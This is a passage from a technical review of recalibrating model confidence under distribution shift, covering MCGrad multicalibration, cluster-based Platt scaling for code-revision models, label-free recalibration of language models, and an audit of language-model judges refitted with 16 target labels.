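One round is usually not enough. The first round corrects regions defined by the old scores, but the correction changes the scores. "New accounts with a score near 0.45" now covers different posts, and their average may be wrong. MCGrad therefore fits new trees with the corrected score as a feature. If f is the probability after the previous round and F is its logit, the new logit is

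θ × (F(x) + h(x, f(x))),

where h is the sum of the new trees and θ is a single fitted number, usually close to 1, that makes up for the small steps the trees take. On four large census datasets, the method ran for 20 to 35 rounds. Limiting it to one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of the 11 public datasets in the benchmark.

### When to stop

At MCGrad's default of 94 trees per round, 35 rounds can produce 3,290 trees, enough to fit a lot of noise. MCGrad therefore holds out part of the labeled data and stops before the round that would raise log loss on the held-out data. It then refits the correction on all the labeled data, using the number of rounds completed before stopping. If the first round raises the held-out log loss, MCGrad leaves the base model unchanged.

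A second safeguard limits how small a region the trees can correct. Among posts with very low scores, a small region may by chance contain no rule-breaking posts, and the trees would then push its probability towards zero. MCGrad requires the sum of f(1 − f) over the examples in each region to be at least 20. A region with scores of 0.5 needs 80 examples, and one with scores of 0.01 needs about 2,000.

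*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rounds approach multicalibration on the training data. When the predictions stop changing, the old and new scores define the same regions, so no error remains that the trees can find. If each round's fit is close to the best possible, the smallest single-round change in predictions over T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T. The bound on the multicalibration error shrinks at the same rate, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

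This guarantee covers only the data used for fitting. On held-out data from five datasets, the multicalibration error typically fell and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. With the standard version of the method, the error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 examples, and around round six on the two with more than 20,000. The theory for new data from the same distribution also supports stopping early. It suggests that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the sample size, so with eight times as much data, the number of rounds should only double.

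### The tests at Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, write that MCGrad corrects hundreds of models and produces more than a million predictions per second. They report results for 147 of these models on two internal platforms. Outsiders can run the published code but cannot check the results from Meta's own models.

The first platform ran live tests on 27 models, all boosted trees that already used Platt scaling. Each test compared the existing version with one that used MCGrad instead, and the MCGrad version was significantly better in 24. The platform judges each test by the measure selected for that model.

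Tax and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve for all 27 models. This measure depends only on how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. It improved on 24 models and stayed about the same on three. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change a ranking, so these gains show that the extra trees learned something the base model had missed, but not that calibration improved. The Brier score, which falls as ranking or calibration improves, is available for only three models, where it fell by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

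The second platform compared 120 models with and without MCGrad on stored test data, and later did the same for 65 models.

| Result with MCGrad | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in ECE | −54% | −58% |
| Change in ECE exceeded by the worst tenth of models | +8% | +26% |

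These are direct measurements of calibration, but the baseline models had no recalibration. Platt scaling might have achieved much of the same improvement.

None of the MCGrad results come from data known to have changed after fitting. Live traffic arrives after training and may well have drifted, but Tax and colleagues do not measure how much. Haimovich and colleagues split their data at random, so their training and test sets come from the same distribution.

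The only hint about shift is discouraging. When Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the models that MCGrad had made worse, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, and in some cases the training and test sets clearly came from different populations. Early stopping can't prevent this kind of harm because it checks only source data. Suppose the website starts checking new accounts more carefully, and the share of rule-breaking posts in the earlier example falls from 45% to 20%. The original score of 0.30 would then be 0.10 too high, while the corrected score of 0.45 would be 0.25 too high. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may worsen predictions after such a change.

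### When simpler methods are enough

Multicalibration is also worth using only if its benefit justifies the labels it needs. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary training and simple recalibration in about 40,000 experiments. The experiments covered eight datasets of tables, images and text, and ten kinds of model, from simple decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. Each dataset had several collections of groups, with groups such as college graduates over 40.

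Holding labels back for multicalibration leaves fewer for training. Hansen and colleagues accounted for this in their comparison by training the ordinary model on all the labels. For example, if a deployer with 10,000 labels would train on 6,000 and use 4,000 for multicalibration, the ordinary model would train on all 10,000.

Models that were calibrated without correction tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. On some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression gave better multicalibration than holding back data for a separate multicalibration step, according to the summary in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026).

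Tax and colleagues say their experience contradicts this. On the 11 public datasets, they corrected a logistic regression with four methods and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in this measure, first for a very large set of automatically generated groups and then for a short list from Hansen and colleagues' study.

| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
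|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A single set of boosted trees, given the listed groups | 12% | 51% |
| The original 2018 algorithm, given the listed groups | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad's large lead in the first column is partly due to the test's design, since two of its rivals had to correct only the listed groups. On those groups, one of the two did almost as well as MCGrad. But isotonic regression was clearly worse than all three multicalibration methods on these groups, which does conflict with the earlier study.

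The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad lowered the error by only 3% and 4% on the two smallest datasets, which have about 11,000 and 30,000 examples, and by 93% on one with 3.2 million. The base model also matters, because a logistic regression misses many patterns that trees can find, which left MCGrad more to correct than a stronger model would have. Because every method corrected the same logistic regression, the benchmark can't show whether the labels would have been more useful for training a better model.

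### Finding groups of questions

Prompts to a language model don't come with features for defining groups, such as the age and sex columns in a table of patients. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) form groups in two ways. They turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and cluster similar prompts. They also ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge. The system must be able to work out a prompt's groups when it answers.

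They prompt the model to say whether its answer is true or false and use the probability of "true" as the initial confidence. Their baseline algorithm works much like MCBoost, correcting one group and score level at a time. It overfits quickly because each correction may rely on only a few questions. With 1,000 labeled questions and ten score levels, a group containing 5% of the questions has an average of five per level.

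Their improved version corrects all scores above or below a threshold within a group, so each correction uses more examples. It also replaces the constant shift with a Platt curve, and stops when the Brier score on held-out questions no longer improves or the next region is too small.

They tested four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The Brier scores in the table are averages over the six sets, with groups formed by clustering. The last column shows the squared calibration error on MMLU, a test with questions from many subjects. This error is computed within each of 16 subjects and then averaged, with groups formed from yes-or-no questions.

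| Method | Brier score | Squared calibration error by subject |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.337 | 0.091 |
| Platt scaling | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| Correct average in each group only | 0.213 | 0.027 |
| Baseline multicalibration | 0.244 | 0.041 |
| Improved multicalibration | 0.212 | 0.023 |

Platt scaling alone accounts for about 98% of the improvement in Brier score. The baseline algorithm did worse than Platt scaling on all six sets, so the precautions against overfitting were essential.

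The results by subject are somewhat better evidence for multicalibration. The improved version had a lower error than Platt scaling in all 16 subjects, although the algorithm was given only the answers to the yes-or-no questions and not the subjects. The difference was small. The square root of the error, which gives the typical gap within a subject, fell from 0.30 to 0.16 with Platt scaling and to 0.15 with multicalibration. For the "miscellaneous" subject, both methods were worse than no correction.

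This tests the method on groups that were not specified to it, but not on new kinds of questions. Detommaso and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for prompts distributed like those in the calibration set.

### One Platt curve per cluster

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters more directly. The researchers asked 14 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to fix bugs, repair security flaws and revise code in response to a reviewer's comment.

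They first looked for a better initial score. In a revision of 200 tokens, the model may give the one token that matters a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.99. The average is still 0.987, so it barely reflects the model's uncertainty about that token. The lowest token probability does reflect it, and this score worked best overall. With the average, Platt scaling often gave nearly the same confidence to every revision.

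Their correction, local Platt scaling, has four steps:

1. Represent each request and its answer as a short list of numbers, and add the model's confidence to the list.
2. Group the labeled examples into clusters of similar ones, leaving out those that fit nowhere.
3. Fit a separate Platt curve in each cluster.
4. Give a new example the curve of its nearest neighbor's cluster. If the neighbor belongs to no cluster, use a single curve fitted on all examples or leave the score unchanged.

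The clusters do not overlap, so this method is simpler than multicalibration. It resembles the nearest-cluster method that Gong and colleagues used on images, but uses a Platt curve instead of a temperature. The table shows results averaged over the 14 models, using the lowest token probability. A revision counts as correct if it brings the code closer to the reference solution.

| Task | ECE, one curve | ECE, curve per cluster | Brier, one curve | Brier, curve per cluster |
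|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| Security repair | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Reviewer comments | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.211 |

For the first two tasks, the test code came from different software projects than the code used for fitting. A single curve transferred well, and clusters added little.

The single curve gave badly calibrated confidences on reviewer comments. Lin and colleagues attribute this to greater variation between examples, but shift is probably a large part of the cause. A Platt curve matches average confidence to accuracy on the data it was fitted on, so without shift, errors in different clusters would mostly cancel in the overall ECE. But this curve was fitted on reviews from before 2022 and tested on reviews from 2022 that a language model had reworded.

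Local scaling lowered ECE for 12 of the 14 models on this task and left it unchanged for the other two. We would expect this if the test set had a different mix of clusters but each cluster's curve still held approximately. But the largest CodeLlama model still had an ECE of 0.18. Without a target-label oracle, we can't calculate what share of the possible improvement local scaling achieved.

The comparison may also favor local scaling. Lin and colleagues tried many cluster settings and reported those that did best on their calibration measures. If they used the test data to choose, some of the gain comes from picking the best settings.

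Neither these tests nor those on MMLU leave a whole cluster or subject out of the fitting data. For a request unlike any labeled example, local scaling may fall back on the single curve, which had an average ECE of 0.185 on the reviewer comments.

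## Recalibrating language models from unlabeled questions

A language model can be well calibrated over a broad mixture of questions but badly calibrated on most of the subjects in it. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found this in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* when they tested LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta, on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Its ECE on all the questions together was lower than on most subjects alone. In one mixture of five subjects, the ECE was 0.02 overall but higher in each subject, and about three and a half times as high in virology.

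### How errors cancel between subjects

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel across subjects, as they did across the two halves of the target in the section on temperature scaling. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 70% of mathematics questions and 90% of history questions, its ECE on an equal mix of the two is zero, although its confidence is 0.10 too high on mathematics and 0.10 too low on history.

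Some of the measured difference between subjects is noise, because each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test. If a perfectly calibrated model answers ten questions with a confidence of 0.8, its accuracy on them differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves jagged, but found the same pattern on a larger dataset.

### Predicting a curve from a few questions

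Users seldom label their questions, but the questions themselves usually reveal the subject. Li and colleagues train a second language model to use this information:

1. Take labeled questions from many domains, and mix a few domains in random proportions, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology.
2. Compute the mixture's precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those above each confidence threshold.
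3. Train the second model to predict this curve at ten thresholds from 20 of the mixture's questions, without their answers.
4. For a new set of questions, show the second model 20 of them and use the curve it predicts.

They repeated the first two steps to make 20,000 training mixtures. The second model, a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, learns which kinds of question make the first model overconfident. Like Yu and colleagues' method for images, this approach relies on labels from other domains.

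A precision curve can be converted into corrected confidences. Suppose the predicted precision is 90% for answers with confidence above 0.8 and 80% for answers with confidence above 0.6. If 50 answers are above 0.8, 45 of them should be correct, and if 100 are above 0.6, 80 of them should be correct. The 50 answers between 0.6 and 0.8 then include 35 correct ones, so their corrected confidence is 35/50, or 0.70.

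The table gives the average ECE on 2,000 test mixtures. PaLM 2 is a Google model from 2023. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies or contradicts another, and its 10 genres and 15 languages make 150 domains. "One temperature" and "one curve" are corrections fitted on all training domains together. The share recovered is relative to the "one temperature" correction.

| Data and model | Raw | One temperature | One curve | Predicted curve | Oracle | Share recovered |
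|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, PaLM 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.009 | 19% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-65B | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 30% |
| XNLI, PaLM 2 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 26% |
| XNLI, unseen domains | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.011 | 24% |

The predicted curve had the lowest error in every row except for the oracle, but most of the avoidable error remained. On XNLI, most of the gain came from replacing a temperature with a more flexible curve rather than from reading the new questions. Compared with the single curve, the predicted curve removed only 7% of the avoidable error on unseen domains and was better on just 55% of the mixtures. Li and colleagues held out 10 of the 150 combinations of genre and language, so the second model had probably seen most of the genres and languages in these domains in other combinations.

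Twenty target labels did not work as well as the predicted curve. In all four rows, a temperature fitted on them gave a higher ECE than applying no correction.

### Meeting a target precision

A deployer may care less about each probability than about a confidence threshold above which, say, 90% of answers are right. For PaLM 2 on MMLU, thresholds from the predicted curve met this target on 85% of the test mixtures, compared with 64% for the single curve. On the unseen XNLI domains, the figures were 74% and 63%.

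Much of this advantage comes from the training loss, which penalizes overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates and so leads to higher thresholds. With equal penalties, the success rate on MMLU was 68%, only four points above the single curve's. The unequal penalties also reduced the share of correct answers kept from 88% to 80%.

For a smaller model, LLaMA-30B, a plain average of the subjects' curves did better than the predicted curve. The average met the 90% target on 72% of mixtures and kept 32% of the correct answers, compared with 68% and 26% for the predicted curve. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-30B is too inaccurate to reach high precision on many training mixtures, which leaves the second model few examples to learn from.

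### A probe in place of target labels

Labels from a single source can also be enough to train a model whose predictions stand in for target labels. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a probe on labeled source questions. The probe is a small model that predicts whether an answer is correct from more information than its confidence score. They then run the probe on unlabeled target questions and fit an isotonic curve from the original confidence to the probe's predictions. If the probe's predictions average 0.65 for target answers with a confidence of 0.8, the curve maps 0.8 to about 0.65.

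The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel at each confidence level. In a simulation, Dey and colleagues compared three probes with the same overall error. For the two whose errors canceled, the fitted curve's squared error was within 0.0001 of the best possible. The third probe's estimates were 0.08 too high everywhere, and its curve's squared error was 0.0064 (0.08²) above the best possible. More unlabeled questions would not reduce that gap.

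With 500 labeled source questions and 500 unlabeled target questions, the method lowered the Brier score by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with isotonic regression on source labels. The tests covered two models with three billion parameters, each under shifts in difficulty, task and subject. Using the probe's own predictions as the confidence lowered the Brier score further in all six cases, so the curve is mainly useful when running the probe on every answer is impossible or impractical.

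In a separate test on harder mathematics problems, the method lowered squared error by 0.0055 for a Llama model but raised it by 0.0008 for a Qwen model. Refitting also lowered the Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, just below the 0.9 threshold for accepting answers without review, so the share accepted fell from 73% to zero. Isotonic regression gives many answers exactly the same score, so a tiny change in that score can move all of them across a threshold.

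### Agreement in place of labels

If no labels are available anywhere, one can ask a model the same question several times and see how often it gives the same answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses this self-agreement to recalibrate reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A second answer can differ from the first, whereas the pseudo-labels for images count every prediction as correct.

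Measuring self-agreement precisely for one question takes many answers, but their method, BASC, needs only two per question:

1. Sample two answers to each of several hundred unlabeled questions.
2. Compute a confidence score for the first answer.
3. Record 1 if the second answer agrees with the first and 0 if it does not.
4. Fit an isotonic curve from the score to these zeros and ones.

Suppose 100 first answers have a score of 0.9. For half of them, the chance that a second answer agrees is 0.9, and for the other half it is 0.5. About 45 + 25 = 70 of the 100 pairs of first and second answers will agree, so the curve maps 0.9 to about 0.70. This is the average self-agreement at that score, which no single pair is enough to determine. Once the curve is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

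One version, BASC-TP, uses the average probability of the response's tokens as the score. Another, BASC-L, first trains a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's internal activity after the response's last token. It then fits the curve on separate questions.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 400 questions per dataset for calibration. The first two columns of the table show the average ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. The other three show it when the calibration questions came from different languages or a different dataset.

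| Method | Mathematics | Question answering | New languages | New mathematics set | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| BASC-TP | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| BASC-L | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| BASC-L with correctness labels | 0.038 | 0.064 | – | – | – |

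### When the questions change

BASC-TP was the best calibrated version on average without shift, but on a new mathematics set it was worse than no correction, with an ECE of 0.140 against 0.101 for raw token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. The two mathematics sets also differ in difficulty for some models. One model answered 87% of the GSM8K questions correctly but only 46% of those from PolyMath. GSM8K consists of school problems in English, while PolyMath is multilingual and the researchers sampled it in eight languages.

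BASC-L held up better, but on a new mathematics set it barely improved on the raw probabilities. Its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.127 without recalibration, and its ECE was 0.095. It helped more on new languages and new question-answering sets.

A deployer with unlabeled target questions can avoid this shift by fitting the curve on those questions. The first two columns then apply instead of the last two. Refitting BASC-L lowers its ECE from 0.095 to 0.046 on mathematics and from 0.157 to 0.119 on question answering. This closes about 86% of the gap to the version with correctness labels on mathematics and 41% on question answering. Refitting requires 800 responses because the model answers each of the 400 questions twice.

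Zollo and colleagues also prove that, whatever the distribution of questions, the calibration error for self-agreement shrinks towards zero as the number n of questions used to fit the curve grows. With high probability it is at most a constant times

n^(−1/6) × √(ln n).

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the later ones to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply under shift. It is also weak at realistic sample sizes: for 400 questions the expression is 0.90, and calibration error can never exceed 1. The good results without shift therefore come from experiments and do not follow from the theorem.

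### A second model as reference

Another model can supply information that self-agreement lacks. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a deployer has an accurate but overconfident model and a weaker but calibrated reference model. If their predictions contradict each other, the accurate model must be the miscalibrated one.

In the paper's example, the first model gives half of a set of investments a 10% chance of doubling in value and the other half a 70% chance, an average of 40%. The reference gives every investment a 50% chance. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the first model's average is ten percentage points too low. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here raises the predictions to 20% and 80%.

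Let a and b be the true rates in the two groups. They must average 50%, so a + b = 1. The change lowers the expected Brier score by

½[(a − 0.1)² − (a − 0.2)²] + ½[(b − 0.7)² − (b − 0.8)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09 = 0.01.

The score improves by the same amount whatever a and b are, but the method guarantees nothing else. If a = 1 and b = 0, every new prediction is off by 0.80, and the average calibration error doesn't change.

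Kong and colleagues prove more generally that a correction that is certain to help exists exactly when no possible pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. The guaranteed improvement is the distance between the old and new predictions, which for the Brier score is the average squared difference.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the reference is imperfect. In the example, the correction still helps as long as the reference's 50% is less than five percentage points too high. The general bound also covers less favorable cases, so it guarantees an improvement here only if the reference is off by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

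### Base models as references

For language models, the natural reference is the base model, which is the model before it is trained to follow instructions. That training often makes a model more accurate but overconfident. Kong and colleagues tested three model families with about eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a corrected version called MMLU-Redux, and CommonsenseQA. They compared their method with disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which fits a temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence close to the base model's, using only the questions on which both models choose the same answer. The table gives ECE on MMLU-Redux and CommonsenseQA.

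| Data and model | Base model | Tuned model | DACA | Kong and colleagues | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama 3.1 | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
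| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Averaged over these six cases, the method lowered ECE from 0.177 to 0.070, while DACA lowered it to 0.090 and a temperature fitted on labels lowered it to 0.051. The method and DACA had almost identical average Brier scores, at about 0.161, and DACA had the lower score in four of the six cases. The method's guarantee, which DACA lacks, therefore does not seem to bring much practical advantage here.

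The method also worked when its assumption that the reference model is calibrated was false. The Ministral base model had an ECE of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, yet using it as a reference lowered the tuned model's calibration error by two thirds. Calibration alone is also not enough to make a reference useful. The gains were much smaller when Kong and colleagues used a dummy reference that shuffled the options and gave each the same probability.

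All these tests fitted and evaluated the correction on the same benchmark, so they show how well it works with unlabeled target questions but not how well it transfers. They also don't show whether base models can serve as references for reasoning models. When Zollo and colleagues had five Qwen3 base models score the full responses of the corresponding reasoning models, the base models tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. This suggests that long reasoning takes base models outside the conditions in which they are calibrated, but it doesn't test the method directly, because the method uses the base model's own answers.

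### Agreement on a wrong answer

A model that has learned a common mistake can repeat it consistently. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 samples, its self-agreement is 0.95 and its accuracy on those 95 is zero. BASC would have received the same ones and zeros if the model had named Canberra equally often, which is the two-world problem from the first section.

For BASC, the calibration error for correctness is at most the calibration error for self-agreement plus the average gap between self-agreement and accuracy at each confidence level. Unlabeled questions can reduce only the first term.

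The results for 100 further answers give an estimate of the second part, because that many answers measure self-agreement almost exactly and the remaining error comes mainly from the difference between agreeing and being right. This error was only 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on question answering. The gap may arise because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, while a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Grading may add to the gap, because the test matched answers to reference answers by their wording and could mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

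BASC had a lower ECE on question answering than the self-agreement it learns to predict, and a likely reason is that overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose half the answers have a self-agreement of 1.0 and are right 85% of the time, and the other half have 0.2 and are right 30% of the time. Using self-agreement as the confidence gives an ECE of 0.125. A method that cannot tell the halves apart gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, and since 57.5% are right, its ECE is only 0.025. The Brier score does reflect this loss of information. Over all the datasets, it was 0.125 for self-agreement among the 100 answers, 0.162 for BASC-L and 0.167 for BASC-TP.

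A probe has the same weakness if a deployer also uses it to judge the result. Dey and colleagues write that "a probe agrees perfectly with itself, correct or not". In one simulation, the worse of two corrections scored higher on a biased probe, and only checking against labels reversed the choice.

### Labels from other domains

The methods differ in how many labels they need from elsewhere, and each has its own condition that must hold on the target.

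| Method | Labels from other data | Unlabeled target data | Condition on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Many domains | 20 questions | Similar questions have similar precision curves |
| Dey and colleagues | One source, 500 questions | 500 questions | The probe's errors cancel at each confidence level |
| Zollo and colleagues | None | 400 questions, two answers each | Self-agreement matches accuracy at each confidence level |
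| Kong and colleagues | None | Questions answered by both models | The reference is close to calibrated |

Labels from other domains help with confident mistakes, but only the kinds that also occur in those domains. If a model is often confidently wrong about virology, Li and colleagues' second model can learn this from labeled virology questions, whereas self-agreement would not reveal it. For a new subject, the second model must extrapolate from the subjects it was trained on. Li and colleagues' method is also limited to multiple-choice questions, while BASC works with free-form answers if a program can check whether two answers agree.

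Checking any of these conditions requires labels from the target. Kong and colleagues calculated how many labels a deployer would need to confirm that the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one. The average was between about 50 and 200 in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and 750 in the ninth. A deployer who collects that many labels could also use them to fit a temperature directly.

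## Sixteen labels from the new task: an audit of language-model judges

If a deployer can label some target data, the simplest remedy is to refit the correction on it. Each label takes time or money, so the number needed matters. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested refitting with only 16 labels in their audit of language-model judges. Each judge reads a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then writes a probability from 0 to 1 that the model's answer is correct. Anyone who uses this number to accept or reject answers needs 0.8 to mean the same thing for code as for arithmetic.

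### The design of the audit

The audit covers eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summarization, programming, and questions that invite common misconceptions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions for each task. Most answers are graded by fixed rules. Code, for example, has to pass the official tests.

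Afrin and Shihab split each task's 40 answers into sets of 24 and 16. When a task is the source, they fit the correction to its set of 24. When it is the target, they take the target labels from its set of 16 and test on its set of 24, so no correction is tested on answers used to fit it.

The main experiment uses eight open judges with one to seven billion parameters. Each judge has eight sources, and each source has seven targets, for a total of 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 transfers. Four newer open judges add 224 transfers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the main experiment with answers from another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, adds 448 more, bringing the total to 1,176.

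The table shows results for the 448 main transfers. The harm rate is the share of transfers where correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels | Change in Brier score (95% interval) | Harm rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.393 |
| Source temperature | 24 source | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 0.13 | 0.281 |
| Source Platt | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 0.34 | 0.371 |
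| Importance-weighted Platt | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.153 to +0.007) | 0.34 | 0.371 |
| Label-shift correction (EM) | 24 source | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 0.49 | 0.439 |
| Multi-domain temperature | 168 from seven other tasks | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 0.17 | 0.271 |
| Target temperature | 16 target | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 0.09 | 0.254 |
| Target Platt | 16 target | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 0.12 | 0.257 |

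The multi-domain method in this audit fits a single temperature on the other seven tasks together, whereas Yu and colleagues' method predicts one for each input.

Sixteen target labels gave the best average and the lowest harm rate, but the source temperature achieved 86% of that improvement without any target labels. The intervals for the three temperature methods overlap heavily. When Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten random splits, the target temperature was always best or tied for best, so its lead is probably real but small.

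The count of 448 transfers also overstates the evidence. A temperature fitted on the target does not depend on the source, so each of its results appears seven times, leaving only 64 distinct combinations of judge and target. The harm rate of 0.09 means that six of those 64 got worse.

The corrected scores are still not very informative. The target temperature lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. These judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.61, and most of the gain came from making them less certain.

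### Why the source temperature worked so well

Suppose a judge gives only scores of 0 or 1. Afrin and Shihab move these scores to 0.000001 and 0.999999, which have logits of −13.8 and 13.8. If the judge is right 70% of the time on the source data, the fitted temperature is 13.8 / logit(0.70) = 16.3. If it is right only 60% of the time on the target data, the correct temperature is 34, about twice as high.

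Even so, the source temperature does almost as well as the correct one. It gives a confidence of 0.70 on the target, which is 0.10 too high, but it reduces the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the correct temperature. This is 94% of the possible improvement. The source temperature works well here because both tasks need much less extreme scores and the exact amount matters little.

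Platt scaling is riskier because its intercept can carry over the source's share of correct answers. Suppose 90% of the source answers are correct and the judge's scores are unrelated to which ones. Platt scaling then gives every answer a probability of 0.90. If only 40% of the target answers are correct, those predictions have a Brier score of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. In the audit, about a fifth of the source-fitted Platt curves were nearly flat like this. Temperature scaling cannot cause this problem because it never moves a score across 0.5.

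### What 16 labels can determine

When the labels come from the target task, the main risk is sampling error. Suppose a judge gives eight answers a logit of 4 (a score of 0.98) and eight a logit of −4 (0.02), and its verdict is right 70% of the time in each group. The correct probabilities are then 0.70 for the first group and 0.30 for the second.

Temperature scaling fits one number to all 16 labels, so the fitted confidence equals the share of the 16 on which the judge favored the correct answer. The standard error of this share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16) = 0.115. Its square, 0.013, is the average increase in Brier score over using the correct probabilities.

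Platt scaling has two parameters and fits each group separately, using eight labels for each. The standard error rises to 0.162 and the average excess loss doubles to 0.026. The judge also has an 11% chance of being right on all eight answers in at least one group, in which case Platt scaling would give that group a probability of practically 0 or 1. Temperature scaling would do this only if the judge were right on all 16 answers, which has a 0.3% chance.

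A raw confidence that is off by d adds d² to the expected Brier score, so fitting a new temperature helps, on average, only if d² is larger than the amount that sampling error adds. The table shows this break-even point for different numbers of labels, again for a judge that is right 70% of the time.

| Target labels | Cost of sampling error, temperature | Cost of sampling error, Platt | Raw error at which a new temperature breaks even |
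|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The judges in the audit were so badly calibrated that 16 labels were usually enough to improve them. Li and colleagues' models were better calibrated to begin with, which helps explain why they got worse when a temperature was fitted on 20 target labels. Their raw ECE was only 0.06 to 0.11, and the break-even point with 20 labels is about 0.10.

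A second parameter is worthwhile if the judge is more reliable when it marks answers correct than when it marks them wrong, or the reverse. Suppose 60% of the answers scored 0.98 are correct and 80% of those scored 0.02 are wrong. A single temperature gives both groups a confidence of 0.70, which is off by 0.10 in each. Platt scaling, which adds the second parameter, can correct both errors, and the benefit outweighs its extra sampling error once there are more than 20 labels.

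Sampling error also affects the test results. Each test set has 24 answers, sorted into four bins of six for the ECE. If six answers each have a 50% chance of being correct, the share that is correct differs from 50% by 16 percentage points on average. Even perfect probabilities of 0.5 would therefore have an ECE of about 0.16, so a large part of the remaining 0.254 is noise.

### When mistakes are rare

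Sixteen labels are less useful for an accurate model, because it may get all sixteen examples right. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models with three to eight billion parameters on mathematics questions. One model, Qwen3-4B, correctly answered 93.8% of the GSM8K school problems. A random sample of 16 of its answers has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes, and minimizing log loss on such a sample would produce the most extreme confidence possible.

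For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labels reduced ECE substantially on all three datasets. The hardest, GSMHard, needed the fewest labels. The model answered only 35% of its questions correctly, so a sample of 50 contains about 32 mistakes, compared with nine on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest including extra wrong answers in the calibration set. The fitting would then have to give those answers less weight, or the correction would underestimate accuracy.

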